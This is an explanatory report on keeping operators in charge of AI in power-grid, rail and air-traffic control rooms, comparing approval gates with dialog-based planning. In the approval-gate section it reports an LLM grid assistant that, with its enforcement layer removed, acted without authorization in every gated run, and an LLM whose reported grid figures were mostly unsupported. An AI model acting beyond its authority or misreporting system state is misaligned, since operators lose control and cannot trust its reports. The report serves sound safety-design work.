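# Human control of AI in critical infrastructure: planning by dialog compared with approval gates

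## How do control rooms work, and where does AI enter them?

People run power grids, railways, air traffic and other critical infrastructure from control rooms. Operators there monitor the network, judge what is likely to go wrong next, and give orders to open a switch, reroute a train or redraw a block of airspace. Software has long helped them monitor and calculate. AI systems can now also propose these orders, and in some designs issue them, so the organizations that run these networks have to decide how operators stay in charge.

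One approach is to have the AI prepare an action and require a person to approve it before it takes effect. Another is to have the operator work out the plan with the AI through dialog, so that the operator can influence the plan while it is being made. How well either approach works depends heavily on the task, especially on how long a decision can wait and how far its effects spread.

### What operators decide

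Grid operators work for transmission system operators, the companies that run a region's high-voltage lines. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written from inside one of these companies, France's RTE, describes them as highly trained engineers who steer power flows, fit in maintenance while the grid is running and, most importantly, prevent blackouts. When operators see trouble coming, they mostly look for remedies by hand and test them in a simulator, relying on experience more than on written rules to judge which are worth trying. Forecasts cover the next few hours in five-minute steps, and the information is spread over dozens of screens.

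Much of the work of running a power grid happens before the day begins. Elia's *Explanatory Note on "Rules for Coordination and Congestion Management"* (2019) describes the Belgian grid operator's process, which starts years ahead with decisions about new lines. Elia fixes its maintenance plan three weeks in advance and analyzes the security of the grid the day before. During the day, it repeats that analysis every hour and checks close to real time whether its planned remedies would still work.

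Train dispatchers work from a timetable that events often disrupt. They can respond by changing a train's speed, path or platform, according to *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, a group that includes staff of grid, rail and air traffic organizations. After an accident or a technical failure, dispatchers have to decide within minutes. When there is a temporary obstruction or a shift in demand, they may have a few hours.

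Air traffic controllers each guide the aircraft in one region of airspace, called a sector, and a supervisor decides when to split a busy sector in two or merge two quiet ones. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, point out that the main limit on airspace capacity is how much traffic controllers can monitor, so the supervisor is in effect managing their workload. The supervisor makes some of these decisions an hour or two ahead, for instance when the military is about to close off some airspace, and others within minutes, as when a controller falls ill. Mussi and colleagues found that supervisors combine information from several platforms, with no integrated tool.

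In all three control rooms, a local decision has effects elsewhere. A train that waits for a late connection occupies a platform that the next train needs, and the delay spreads along the line. For power grids, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) defines an "influence factor" that measures how much an outage outside one operator's area changes flows or voltages inside it. If the factor exceeds a set threshold, the operator must count that outage among the threats to its own grid. Several people may therefore have a stake in one decision, but usually only one of them has the authority to make it. In air traffic control, that person is a supervisor or a controller. On the grid, operating rules name a lead operator in advance.

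### Congestion, and the rule that one failure must not matter

Congestion on the power grid is the clearest example of a problem where AI might prepare the decision. A power line heats up as it carries more current, and the hot metal expands, so every line has a thermal limit. The grid is congested when the flow on a line exceeds this limit, or would exceed it if another element failed. If the overload lasts, protective equipment disconnects, or "trips", the line. Its power immediately shifts to the remaining lines, some of which may then overload and trip too, and this can start a blackout.

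Grid operators follow the N-1 criterion, which requires the rest of the grid to keep working within its limits after the loss of any one element on a list of credible failures. The European Commission requires operators to simulate those failures at least every 15 minutes. If a simulated failure would break a limit even after every available remedy, the grid is in an "alert state", although nothing has gone wrong yet. Much of a grid operator's work concerns failures that have not happened and probably will not.

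Suppose two identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, are the only route between a wind region and a city. If each carries 50, either can fail and the other can carry the full load. If one fails when each carries 55, the remaining line would be at 110 percent of its limit, and at 70 each it would be at 140 percent. Lines can tolerate a modest overload for a while, typically about 115 to 120 percent of the limit for a quarter of an hour at Elia. With 55 on each line, the operator may therefore wait for a failure before responding, provided that a remedy is available and can take full effect within that quarter-hour. With 70, the operator has to act before anything fails. NERC, in *Determination of Practical Transmission Relaying Loadability Settings*, similarly requires that protective equipment in North America not trip an overloaded line so early that operators lose the chance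 to relieve it themselves.

The responses are called remedial actions. Operators can switch lines and substation connections so that power takes another route, or adjust special transformers that push flow from one line to another. They can also redispatch, which means telling some power plants to produce less and others more. In an emergency, they can cut off customers. All of these actions carry some risk. The Commission's rules require operators to consider, for instance, that switching can itself cause a failure or a short-circuit. These risks are one reason to care about the commit step, when a plan becomes an order to the physical system.

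An assistant built for congestion covers only part of what an operator has to watch, because overloaded lines are not the only cause of blackouts. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published an expert panel's findings on the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal. The panel traced it to a combination of factors that included oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators disconnecting in quick succession.

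### The last time to decide

Every remedy takes time to work, so there is a latest moment at which choosing it still makes sense. Mussi and colleagues call this moment the "last time to decide". It equals the deadline for the effect minus the action's lead time.

Suppose a forecast at 14:00 shows that a line will trip at 14:20, and that relieving it by switching takes 8 minutes from the order. The order must go out by 14:12, which leaves twelve minutes for the operator to notice the warning, for a person or a tool to find and simulate candidate actions, and for a person to review the result. If noticing takes two minutes and a manual search takes seven, three are left for review. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that recommends switching actions in under three seconds. With a tool that fast, the operator would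 have almost ten minutes for review.

Some remedies would have been too slow. Marot and colleagues note that switching is quick, while starting up generation can take a few hours. To use a plant that needs two hours to start, operators would have had to decide by 12:20, long before the warning appeared. Operators therefore settle most congestion in advance, when they have time to compare options.

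Deciding early has a drawback too, because forecasts improve as the event approaches. Marot and colleagues describe a small case in which an operator at 7:00 sees two possible incidents. The first, in area 1 around 9:00, has three possible remedies, all of which would still work after the incident. The second, in area 2 around 8:30, has a single remedy that the operator must apply beforehand, with only a couple of minutes left to choose. By 8:00 a fresh simulation may show that the problem in area 1 has disappeared, in which case waiting was right. Acting in area 2 might also make area 1 less secure. Under the Commission's rules, operators are to activate remedies as close to real time as the activation time and the urgency allow. Followed strictly, this pushes decisions towards the last time to decide, and any human review has to fit into whatever time the operator has kept in reserve.

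### How much of a decision a machine can do

"The AI decides" and "the human decides" are too coarse for work like this. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split it into four classes of function: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Designers can automate each of these separately, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. For the overloaded line the two ends look roughly like this:

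| Function | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The operator reads line loads off several screens | Software gathers the readings and shows the lines at risk |
| Analyzing it | The operator simulates failures one at a time | Software simulates every listed failure and forecasts the overload |
| Selecting an action | The operator thinks of a remedy and tests it | The AI picks the remedy |
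| Implementing it | The operator orders each switch separately | The system sends the whole switching sequence |

The degree of automation is how much of this work, from gathering information to acting, the machine does. It is a choice about the whole system rather than a property of the AI model. For example, the 2023 grid assistant's developers first trained its agent to run a grid without any human. They then put the agent in a tool that offers the operator several switching actions and applies the one the operator selects.

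An older scale by Sheridan and Verplank distinguishes more finely who makes the final decision. PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, gives a revised version with eight steps. At step five, the computer chooses an action and performs it if the human approves. At step six, it performs the action unless the human disapproves. Engineers call the first management by consent and the second management by exception, and they differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator in the example is busy with another alarm at 14:12, the deadline passes and the line trips under management by consent, while under management by exception the computer carries out the switching even if no one has looked at it.

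AI has entered rail, grid and air traffic control rooms unevenly. Swiss Federal Railways' traffic management system monitors trains in real time and offers routing options, and Deutsche Bahn has an automatic dispatching assistant. Leyli-abadi and colleagues report that grid engineers still have limited access to automated decision support, and name GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. Other work is still in simulation. AI4REALNET, a European research project, has demonstrated AI recommendations for grid, rail and air traffic operators in digital test environments, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results.

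### One overload, two designs

An approval gate is a point where the system holds an AI's proposal (a specific action or plan) until a person approves or rejects it. The operator's influence comes at the end, after the AI has completed the proposal.

In dialog-based planning, the operator shapes the AI's plan over several turns by setting goals and constraints, correcting drafts or supplying part of the plan. The plan that reaches the commit step is therefore partly the operator's work.

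With an approval gate, the AI finds a switching action for the line that will trip at 14:20 within seconds and displays it with a simulation of the result. The operator has until 14:12 to check and approve it. If the operator knows that a repair crew is at the substation involved but the AI lacks this information, the operator can only reject the proposal, then wait for another or search by hand in the time that remains.

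With dialog, the operator might begin by telling the AI to leave that substation alone. The AI returns two plans that respect the constraint. The operator asks how each would fare if the wind picked up, chooses the second, moves one switching step to a different station, and gives the order at 14:10. The operator could use what they knew about the crew to shape the plan from the start, rather than having to reject a finished plan because of it. But every turn used up some of the twelve minutes, and an operator who kept asking questions could have improved the plan and still missed the deadline.

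The two can also be combined, since nothing prevents an operator from shaping a plan through dialog and then passing it through a gate.

### What can happen to the operator

Researchers describe how such designs affect operators using terms such as workload and situation awareness. Workload is the demand a task places on a person's attention and time, which researchers often measure with the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire. Mussi and colleagues describe operators' workload in all three sectors as already substantial, and argue that AI should reduce it without reducing transparency or operators' control. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator who perceives that a line is at 110 percent must also understand why and anticipate which line will be affected if this one trips.

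Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. An operator who rarely checks a system that almost never fails may be dividing attention sensibly. Automation bias is following an automated suggestion instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. These two faults often occur together. An operator is complacent if they approve the 14:00 switching action without opening the simulation, even though such proposals are wrong fairly often. An operator who opens the simulation, sees a warning that doesn't fit the proposal, and approves it anyway shows automation bias.

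The out-of-the-loop problem is the reduced ability to notice a failure and take over after a period of only supervising. It can arise within a single shift, such as when an operator watches the system handle a busy morning and then suddenly has to take over in the afternoon. Marot and colleagues also worry about deskilling, a related problem that develops more slowly. Today's operators know their part of the grid in depth, but years of persuasive recommendations could reduce that knowledge, leaving them less able to take over when the system fails. The researchers advise having operators continue to solve some problems by hand.

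## What does an approval gate do, and what does it ask of the operator?

Many recent designs for approval gates come from software engineering, where AI agents edit files and run programs, and developers want a user to approve some of those actions first. The designs carry over to control rooms fairly well, except when nobody answers, because relieving an overloaded line can't be put off the way a file edit can.

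### From proposal to log

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin for Transmission System* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an approval gate built into an assistant for grid operators. The assistant is based on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It works on a digital twin, a simulation of the Greek transmission network that takes in real measurements. Operators type requests, and the LLM chooses among nine tools that retrieve data, simulate the grid or start a forecast. The tool that simulates the loss of a line and the two that start forecasts need approval. None of the tools can operate switches on the real grid, so little is at stake at this gate, but a gate for switching orders could work the same way.

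The LLM writes its proposal in a fixed format that names a tool and its settings. A separate program, which the LLM cannot bypass, then checks that the tool is on the list of allowed tools, that the settings are valid (with no impossible dates, for example), and that the LLM has steps left. Switching proposals can go through similar checks. For example, *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a model that proposes which lines to open when a utility shuts off power to prevent wildfires. The model writes in a restricted grammar, so ordinary grid software can test each proposal.

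If the action needs approval, the program suspends it and the operator's dashboard shows a prompt with an explanation. The prompt comes with a single-use token that is valid for one user, one session and one exact action, and expires after 300 seconds by default. The operator has to confirm in the dashboard, and typing "my supervisor has already approved this" into the chat doesn't count as approval.

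The token is valid only for the exact action, so an operator who wants to change a setting needs a new proposal. Other gates could let the operator edit the action directly, but the automatic checks would then have to run again because they passed only the original. When an approver rejects an action, the design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) sends the approver's reasons back to the agent, which can use them in its next plan.

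After approval, the system should execute what the operator saw. *Agent-First Tool API* ensures this by storing a snapshot of the whole proposal and resuming from it. But the grid may change between the simulation and the approval. Suppose a switching action is simulated at 14:01, another line goes out of service at 14:05, and the operator approves the action at 14:09 on the basis of the simulation. The simulation no longer describes the grid. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling software agents, therefore re-evaluates the approved action against the current state before executing it.

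Grid equipment already has a two-step safeguard called select-before-operate. The first command reserves a switch, and the second moves it. Schneider Electric's *Control Models* explains that the reservation keeps other devices from operating the switch. The *Relion Protection and Control REF615R Technical Manual* describes an ABB protective device that also checks whether the sender has the authority to give the command and uses interlocks to block unsafe commands. These safeguards work the same way whether a person or an AI chose the action. They can stop a forbidden command, but they can't determine whether opening a particular switch is a good remedy for a particular overload. The operator must judge that at the approval gate.

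Finally, the system writes a log. The system that Mylonas and colleagues built records the approval and the completed action as separate events, and also keeps rejected and expired requests.

### What goes behind the gate

Relieving a line may take several switching steps. An operator who approves each step separately can stop halfway, but a half-finished sequence may leave the grid in a worse state than either doing nothing or finishing. Approving the whole plan at once lets the operator judge the end result, but relies on conditions staying the same between steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends presenting related actions together, such as five file changes in one request. Similarly, *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations that requires the user's approval before submitting any complete workflow, even if the user has turned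 off confirmation for routine commands. On a grid, one approval could cover the whole sequence, with an automatic check before each step. The designers would then have to make sure that the grid is safe at every point where the sequence might stop.

They also have to decide which actions need a gate. Gating every action is the simplest rule, but people then tend to click approve by reflex, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls "approval fatigue". In that framework, software sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether someone could undo them. It blocks some, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. On a power grid, the allowed actions would make up a safe envelope, meaning limits, enforced by ordinary engineering, within which an AI may act without asking. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) would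 let automation balance loads within milliseconds, because people are too slow, but would require approval for restoring service or reconfiguring the network.

It is harder to tell whether an action can be undone on a grid than on a computer. Operators can normally close a line after opening it, but whether they can do so at a given moment depends on the rest of the network. UCTE, then the association of European grid operators, describes an example in its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004). After a Swiss line tripped, heavy flows elsewhere pushed the alternating voltages at its two ends so far out of step that a protective device blocked every attempt to close it. A list of "reversible" actions drawn up under normal conditions could therefore be wrong in an emergency.

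*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also suggests removing the gate for types of action that users always approve. That seems risky in a control room, because a long run of approvals may mean either that the proposals are good or that the approver has stopped reading them, and the approval log looks the same in both cases.

Some actions could require two approvers. The second may catch what the first missed, but both have to be free before the deadline for deciding, and each may rely on the other to check. A second approver probably helps most when an action affects a neighboring operator's area, since the neighbor knows things the first approver doesn't. Staffing also limits this option. The Swiss coordination center had one operator on shift during the 2003 blackout, and planned to move to two afterwards.

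### When nobody answers

When no one responds to a software agent's approval request, the usual default is to refuse the action. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) either terminates the action or keeps holding it when the request times out. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) recommends refusal when an approver doesn't respond, and it forbids going ahead on a timeout if the software has paused an action to gather more information. This makes sense for an email or a file deletion, where waiting usually does little harm.

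On an overloaded grid, refusing an action can let damage happen, and the blackout of 2003 shows how quickly. At 03:01 a flashover to a tree tripped the Swiss line, and much of its load moved to a second line nearby. The second line could carry the overload for about 15 minutes, but the operators didn't know this. They tried to reconnect the first line, and at 03:11 they phoned Rome to ask Italy to import 300 megawatts less. The reduction took effect at 03:21. At 03:25 the second line tripped, probably because it had heated up and sagged towards a tree. About 12 seconds later Italy was cut off from the European network, and its grid collapsed two and a half minutes after that.

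The overload had to be cleared by about 03:16. The import reduction took ten minutes from the call, so it had to be decided on by about 03:06, five minutes before the call was made. The reduction was also too small. According to UCTE, the right remedy was to shut down the pumps at Italian storage plants, which were drawing about 3,500 megawatts in total.

No AI was involved, but suppose that at 03:02 an assistant had proposed shutting down the pumps, and the Swiss operator had been too busy with the first line to look. If the gate refused any request not approved within 300 seconds, this one would have expired at 03:07. The second line would still have tripped, even though the gate had worked as designed.

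For the line in the earlier example, designers have roughly three choices:

| If nobody answers by 14:12 | Effect on the line | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's action goes ahead | Switching relieves it in time | Nobody has checked the action, and a repair crew may be at the substation |
| Nothing happens | The line trips at 14:20 | Other lines take over its load and may trip too |
| The system carries out a fallback that operators approved in advance | The fallback relieves it, if it is fast enough | The fallback may cost more or no longer suit the state of the grid |

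The fallback is the best of the three only if someone has prepared it.

 

Grid operators are well placed to prepare fallbacks, because the N-1 criterion already requires them to have countermeasures ready for each credible failure. Operators who approve a fallback in advance still give consent, but they do so when they have time to think. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad, recommends failsafe mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control. However, manual control is a poor fallback if the approval request timed out because the operator was busy.

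A fixed time limit can also expire too early. If the AI makes its proposal at 14:02, a 300-second token expires at 14:07, even though the operator could still decide for another five minutes. It would make more sense to base the limit on the latest time the operator can decide, and to alert a second person a few minutes before then.

### Consent and exception

Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they strongly preferred management by consent, where automation acts only if the pilot approves, to management by exception, where it acts unless the pilot objects. The pilots most often gave control as their reason. High time pressure, high workload or a less critical task shifted their preferences towards management by exception. That shift is easy to defend for unimportant tasks, but harder to defend under time pressure or high workload, because a busy pilot is also less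 able to catch a bad action before it happens. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2 percent said that automation had surprised them at some point.

The survey measured what pilots want, which may differ from what works. Management by consent has some experimental support. *Automation and Multiple UA Control* (van Dijk and de Reus) cites a study in which it gave better results than management by exception when operators controlled up to four unmanned aircraft. But requiring consent does not guarantee a careful check. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) found that pilots in a simulator often failed to notice, and so failed to stop, automated actions that conflicted with their clearances or goals.

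Management by exception can also mean watching a whole process, with no specific proposal to veto. Dekker and Woods studied this in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999) for "free flight", a plan to let aircraft choose their own routes while controllers step in only when necessary. They gave four controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot the rules of free flight and had them work through incidents together. In one incident, two streams of traffic cross, and an aircraft loses its radio and altitude reporting just after announcing a climb, so nobody knows its height or where it intends to land.

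One controller proposed taking direct control of all incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be a "mad scramble" and might use twice the space needed. Having every crew announce its maneuvers would overload the controller with messages. Taking over only the leading aircraft would mix two kinds of control in the same airspace and might bring aircraft closer together. A general warning would help little while nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

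Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Controllers who intervene early must restrict many flights on thin evidence, while those who wait for better evidence take over a situation that has deteriorated, with little time to fix it. They argue that training cannot remove the dilemma, and that an alarm only moves it to the choice of threshold, which designers typically set so that the alarm sounds too early or too late. They would rather have the automation continuously show how much difficulty it is having, so that the supervisor can ask about the problem and step in gradually.

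The study was small and exploratory, with static radar pictures and no hard time limit, so it is weak evidence of how often controllers would get stuck. It also applies less directly to a veto on a single switching action, where the operator knows what the AI is about to do and when, but still has to find a reason to object before time runs out.

### What the approver has to know

To make a real decision at an approval gate, the operator needs to know the current state of the grid, what the proposed action would do to it, what the alternatives are, and what will happen if they refuse.

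An LLM can misreport even the present state of the grid. In the assistant that Mylonas and colleagues built, the LLM cannot write numbers into its answers. It can only point to results from the grid software, which the system then displays with their units and times. When the researchers removed this mechanism, results from the grid software supported the numbers in only 39.2 percent of the answers. The system also reports a failed simulation as unavailable, never as zero violations, which an operator could easily mistake for a safe result.

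Knowing an action's purpose helps an operator judge its effect. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) notes that cockpit systems give plenty of feedback about what they are doing but little about why. A grid operator who learns that the AI proposes opening a line to guard against the loss of a certain transformer can reject the action if that transformer is already out of service.

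Without alternatives, the operator can only compare the proposal with options they think of themselves. Olson describes a study in which pilots often followed risky suggestions from a flight-planning aid that didn't account for where hazardous weather was heading. He argues that people lose some of their authority when a system's reasoning is too complex for them to assess, even if they formally have the last word.

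Software designs tend not to show what happens if the user refuses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* proposes showing the approver the action, the reason for it, what it will change and how to undo it. That may be enough for a file, which stays as it was if the user refuses. For an overloaded power line, the screen should also show when the line will trip if the operator refuses and finds no other remedy, which lines would then be overloaded, and how long the operator has to decide. The Swiss operators in 2003 knew that their second line was overloaded, but not how long they had to act.

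### The case for gates

An approval gate stops a bad action before it can do harm, provided the approver recognizes that it is bad, so the operator has nothing to repair afterwards. CISA and its partners warn that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They advise limiting how much AI does this without a human in the loop.

The rule behind a gate is also simple enough for software to enforce. Mylonas and colleagues ran their assistant 1,416 times with four different LLMs, including on tasks designed to trick it, and no gated action ran without approval. When they removed the enforcement layer, the same model acted without authorization in all 45 runs that called for approval. The layer added only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. These tests show that software can enforce a gate regardless of which model is behind it, but they did not cover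 the judgment of the people using it. It would be much harder to write a comparable test for whether an operator had enough influence on a plan.

Gates also make it clear who decided. The log records what the AI proposed, who approved it and what the system then did, so investigators don't have to rely on anyone's memory. The joint guidance recommends giving the AI its own identity in such logs, distinct from those of people and other machines.

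This clarity can be unfair to the approver. Olson describes a "double bind" in which pilots are responsible for a system but lack the authority to take every action they might need. An operator at a gate has the authority to refuse, but may lack the time or information to use it well. An operator with thirty seconds, one option and no simulation of the alternative would still appear in the log as having approved the action.

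## How does an operator shape an AI plan through dialog?

When an operator rejects a plan at an approval gate, the AI may learn only that the plan is unacceptable. Some gates also give the AI the operator's reasons, which is the start of a dialog. In dialog-based planning, the operator and the AI routinely work through such exchanges.

### The cycle

The operator first sets a goal and some limits. The AI searches for plans that respect them and shows one or more, with their advantages and drawbacks. The operator then changes a limit, or locks a part of the plan that looks right, and the AI searches again. They repeat this until the operator is satisfied or time runs out, and a plan reaches the commit step.

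Computer scientists call this mixed-initiative planning, and a group at the University of Rochester built an early version. Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996), in *TRAINS-95*, describe a system that helps a user route trains between North American cities by speech, keyboard or mouse. It draws a route as soon as it has enough information, without first collecting every requirement, and the user criticizes the result. In one session, the user asked for a route from Atlanta to Syracuse via Charleston and Pittsburgh. The system drew one through Cincinnati and warned of delays from construction there, so the user chose to go via Charleston and Buffalo instead. The same user had just accepted a five-hour delay at Toledo, so it would have been hard to write a rule about delays in advance that fitted both choices.

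Proposing actions is only part of such a conversation. The researchers analyzed an hour of dialog between people solving problems together and found that suggesting actions made up 23 percent of the utterances, evaluating and comparing options 25 percent, and establishing the facts and clarifying what someone meant 13 percent each.

In a trial of TRAINS-95, 16 students completed the task in 73 of 80 sessions after watching a two-minute training video. The researchers had weakened the route planner so that users would have to step in. The trial shows that people with little training can plan by dialog, but not that dialog produces better plans than a strong planner working alone.

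### The cycle as an optimization problem

At each turn the AI solves an optimization problem, and the operator's feedback changes that problem. It can take this form:

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_i w_i\, f_i(x, s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_j(x, s) \le 0 \ \text{for every } j, \quad x \in C_t$$

Here $x$ is a plan and $s$ is the forecast. Each $f_i$ measures something undesirable about the plan, such as the load on the most heavily loaded line or the number of switching steps, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much that measure counts. The $g_j$ express physical limits, such as a line's thermal limit. $C_t$ is the set of plans that satisfy everything the operator has demanded by turn $t$.

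Suppose the AI finds two plans for an overloaded line. Plan A brings the line down to 85 percent of its limit in four switching steps, and plan B brings it down to 95 percent in one. If each plan's score is the load in percent plus 2 points per step, and lower is better, A scores 93 and B scores 97, so A ranks first. If the operator raises the weight to 5 points per step, A scores 105 and B scores 100, so B ranks first. But if plan A involves a substation where a repair crew is working, the operator should use a constraint to rule it out regardless of its score, rather than try to discourage it by adjusting weights.

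| What the operator tells the AI | What changes in the problem |
|---|---|
| Fewer switching steps matter more than a few percent of load | The weights $w_i$ |
| Leave this substation alone | $C_t$ loses every plan that uses it |
| Keep this switching step | $C_t$ retains only plans that contain it |
| Also consider how hard the plan is to reverse | The sum gains a new $f_i$ |
| Assume that the wind picks up | The forecast $s$, and with it the predicted loads |

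The physical limits are missing from the table because an operator should not be able to talk the AI out of them.

Each new constraint can only rule out plans, so the best remaining plan either stays as good or gets worse. Enough constraints may leave no plan at all. The operator then needs to know which constraints conflict, and this can be surprisingly hard for a system to explain usefully.

### Four channels for feedback

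Operators can enter feedback as structured constraints, as a sketch of part of the plan, by comparing and criticizing options, or in ordinary language.

A structured constraint is an entry in a form or a setting on a screen, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. MAPGEN, the planning tool for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, had an editor for such constraints (Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, in *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling*, edited by Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan, 2005). Scientists could require three images of the atmosphere to be at least thirty minutes and at most six hours apart, but they couldn't express a preference for spacing them as far apart as possible. In the formula, they could change $C_t$ but not add an $f_i$. When an activity didn't fit into the plan, MAPGEN could list the conflicting constraints. The list sometimes ran to hundreds of items,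 and in practice only the developers used it during planning. Bresina and colleagues later found ways to shorten such lists by about a factor of ten.

With a sketch, the operator supplies a few steps and the AI fills in the rest. This suits people who know roughly what they want to do but have no time to work out the details. But a sketch may contain mistakes. *A Mixed-initiative Framework for Robust Plan Sketching* (Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, 2003) presents a method, developed at the research institute SRI, for handling actions whose preconditions don't hold and actions that the plan doesn't need. The user and the system repair the sketch together. For instance, a grid operator might sketch a plan that uses a line that is out for maintenance. If the system refused the sketch, it would throw away the useful steps too.

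Comparing options is less work for the operator, who only has to react to what is on the screen. People often discover what they care about this way, like the user who saw the route through Cincinnati. But operators can only react to the options the AI shows them.

An operator can give all of these kinds of feedback in ordinary language. *TRIPS* (Ferguson and Allen, 1999) presents the Rochester group's next system, which combined spoken dialog with maps and charts for planning transport. In one scenario, the user plans the evacuation of an island before a hurricane. *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning* (Allen and Ferguson, 2002) argues that such a system needs "plan stability", meaning that a new constraint should change the plan as little as possible. If the system computes a new optimum from scratch at every turn, the user may get back a plan they no longer recognize. A grid operator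 would then have to check every step again, with less time before the deadline. Designers can prevent this by adding the distance from the previous plan as another $f_i$. MAPGEN similarly kept activities as close as it could to their earlier times.

### How GridOptions finds its options

With GridOptions, the tool in TenneT's Dutch control room, operators shape the plan mainly by comparing strategies. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which covers part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations, in an area where there is demand to connect many solar parks. Its only remedy is to change the connections inside substations. Lines in a substation attach to metal bars called busbars. Opening the coupler between two busbars splits the substation into two separate points, which changes the routes power takes through the grid. A strategy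 specifies the layout of all nine substations for each time step of the following day.

The tool finds strategies in five stages:

1. It calculates the flows for every permitted layout at every time step, both in normal operation and after each possible failure. Layouts with more than three open couplers are not permitted, nor are those in which one failure would cut off part of the grid.
2. It keeps a smaller set of layouts, favoring those that stay within the limits for the longest time.
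3. It treats the day as a network of possible layouts and finds the cheapest path through it. The cost is a weighted sum of five things: the load in normal operation, the load after a failure, the number of times operators must switch, the number of open couplers, and the amount of switching between one layout and the next. The tool repeats this search for many randomly drawn sets of weights.
4. It groups the strategies by the substations they use. From each group it picks the best on each objective, the best on average, and a few with the least frequent switching. This leaves about 20 to 30.
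5. It runs these through the simulator that operators already use, since the first stage relies on a faster approximation, and displays the results in a table.

Because the weights are random, nobody has to decide beforehand what percentage of load a switching step is worth. Operators see plans that are best under different answers, and they settle the question by choosing a plan. The grouping in the fourth stage matters just as much, because without it they might get thirty slight variations of the same plan.

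TenneT first deployed a more limited version, because the full search took too long and operators would have had to understand a new set of strategies every day. It ran the search offline on past days and gave operators a fixed shortlist, which it planned to update perhaps once a month. Each day, it simulated only the strategies on this list. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 percent, though they left a detailed analysis of many days to a later article.

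### Evidence for and against

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as an application of "evaluative AI". The term comes from Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), which argues that people tend to fixate on an option once a machine has recommended it, and that explanations often don't help because they only give reasons for the recommendation. Miller proposes that the machine give evidence for and against each option, including options that people think of themselves. In GridOptions, a low load after a failure would count in favor of a strategy, and a large number of switching steps would count against it. The operator can weigh this evidence against information that isn't in the model.

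Miller recommends this approach for infrequent decisions that have medium or high stakes and leave time to explore. He expects it to take more mental effort than following a recommendation, and admits that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence.

Experiments on showing people evidence about possible answers have given mixed results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), Le and colleagues compared this approach with two others on a house-price task. Participants who received evidence about several possible answers under-relied on the AI less than those who received only an explanation. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), Kornowicz asked people to estimate how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. Letting one group click to see evidence for and against brought no significant improvement,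 and participants engaged with the evidence only superficially. Both tasks are very different from control-room work. Trained operators might make better use of evidence about a grid they know well, but they might also skip it when they are busy.

GridOptions puts only part of Miller's idea into practice. In the version that Leyli-abadi and colleagues examined, operators could compare the tool's strategies but couldn't enter their own remedy for comparison. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, also call the tool's assistance "one-way", although Viebahn helped to build it. Information goes from the AI to the operator but not back. An operator can sort, filter and choose strategies, but can't specify the layout of one substation and have the tool search again with that layout fixed. In the formula, the operator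 can pick an $x$ but can't change the problem.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that TenneT should explore more advanced interaction only after the current tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable, so that operators have time to learn how it works and decide how far to trust it.

### Three dialogs for three time frames

Koster and colleagues have designed a possible two-way version. They asked operators to think aloud during two sessions in TenneT's control room, and found that decisions depended strongly on how much time was left and how certain the forecast was. They therefore propose a different pattern of collaboration for each time frame. The designs include a sketch of an interface but are untested, although operators have tried the existing GridOptions tool in a user test.

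| | Real time | Intraday | Day-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Low | Medium | High |
| Result of the dialog | One plan | A set of staggered plans | Groups of plans for different forecasts |
| Operator's part | Narrows the search and carries out the plan | Sets priorities, develops and evaluates plans | Identifies patterns of congestion |
| AI's part | Searches fast within narrow limits | Searches around what the operator has fixed | Searches under several forecasts |

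The real-time pattern applies when part of the grid has just failed. The operator restricts the search to one region and a few minutes. The AI looks for plans that would still work if a second element failed, and the operator picks one. There may be time for another round, but the aim is to relieve the overload quickly.

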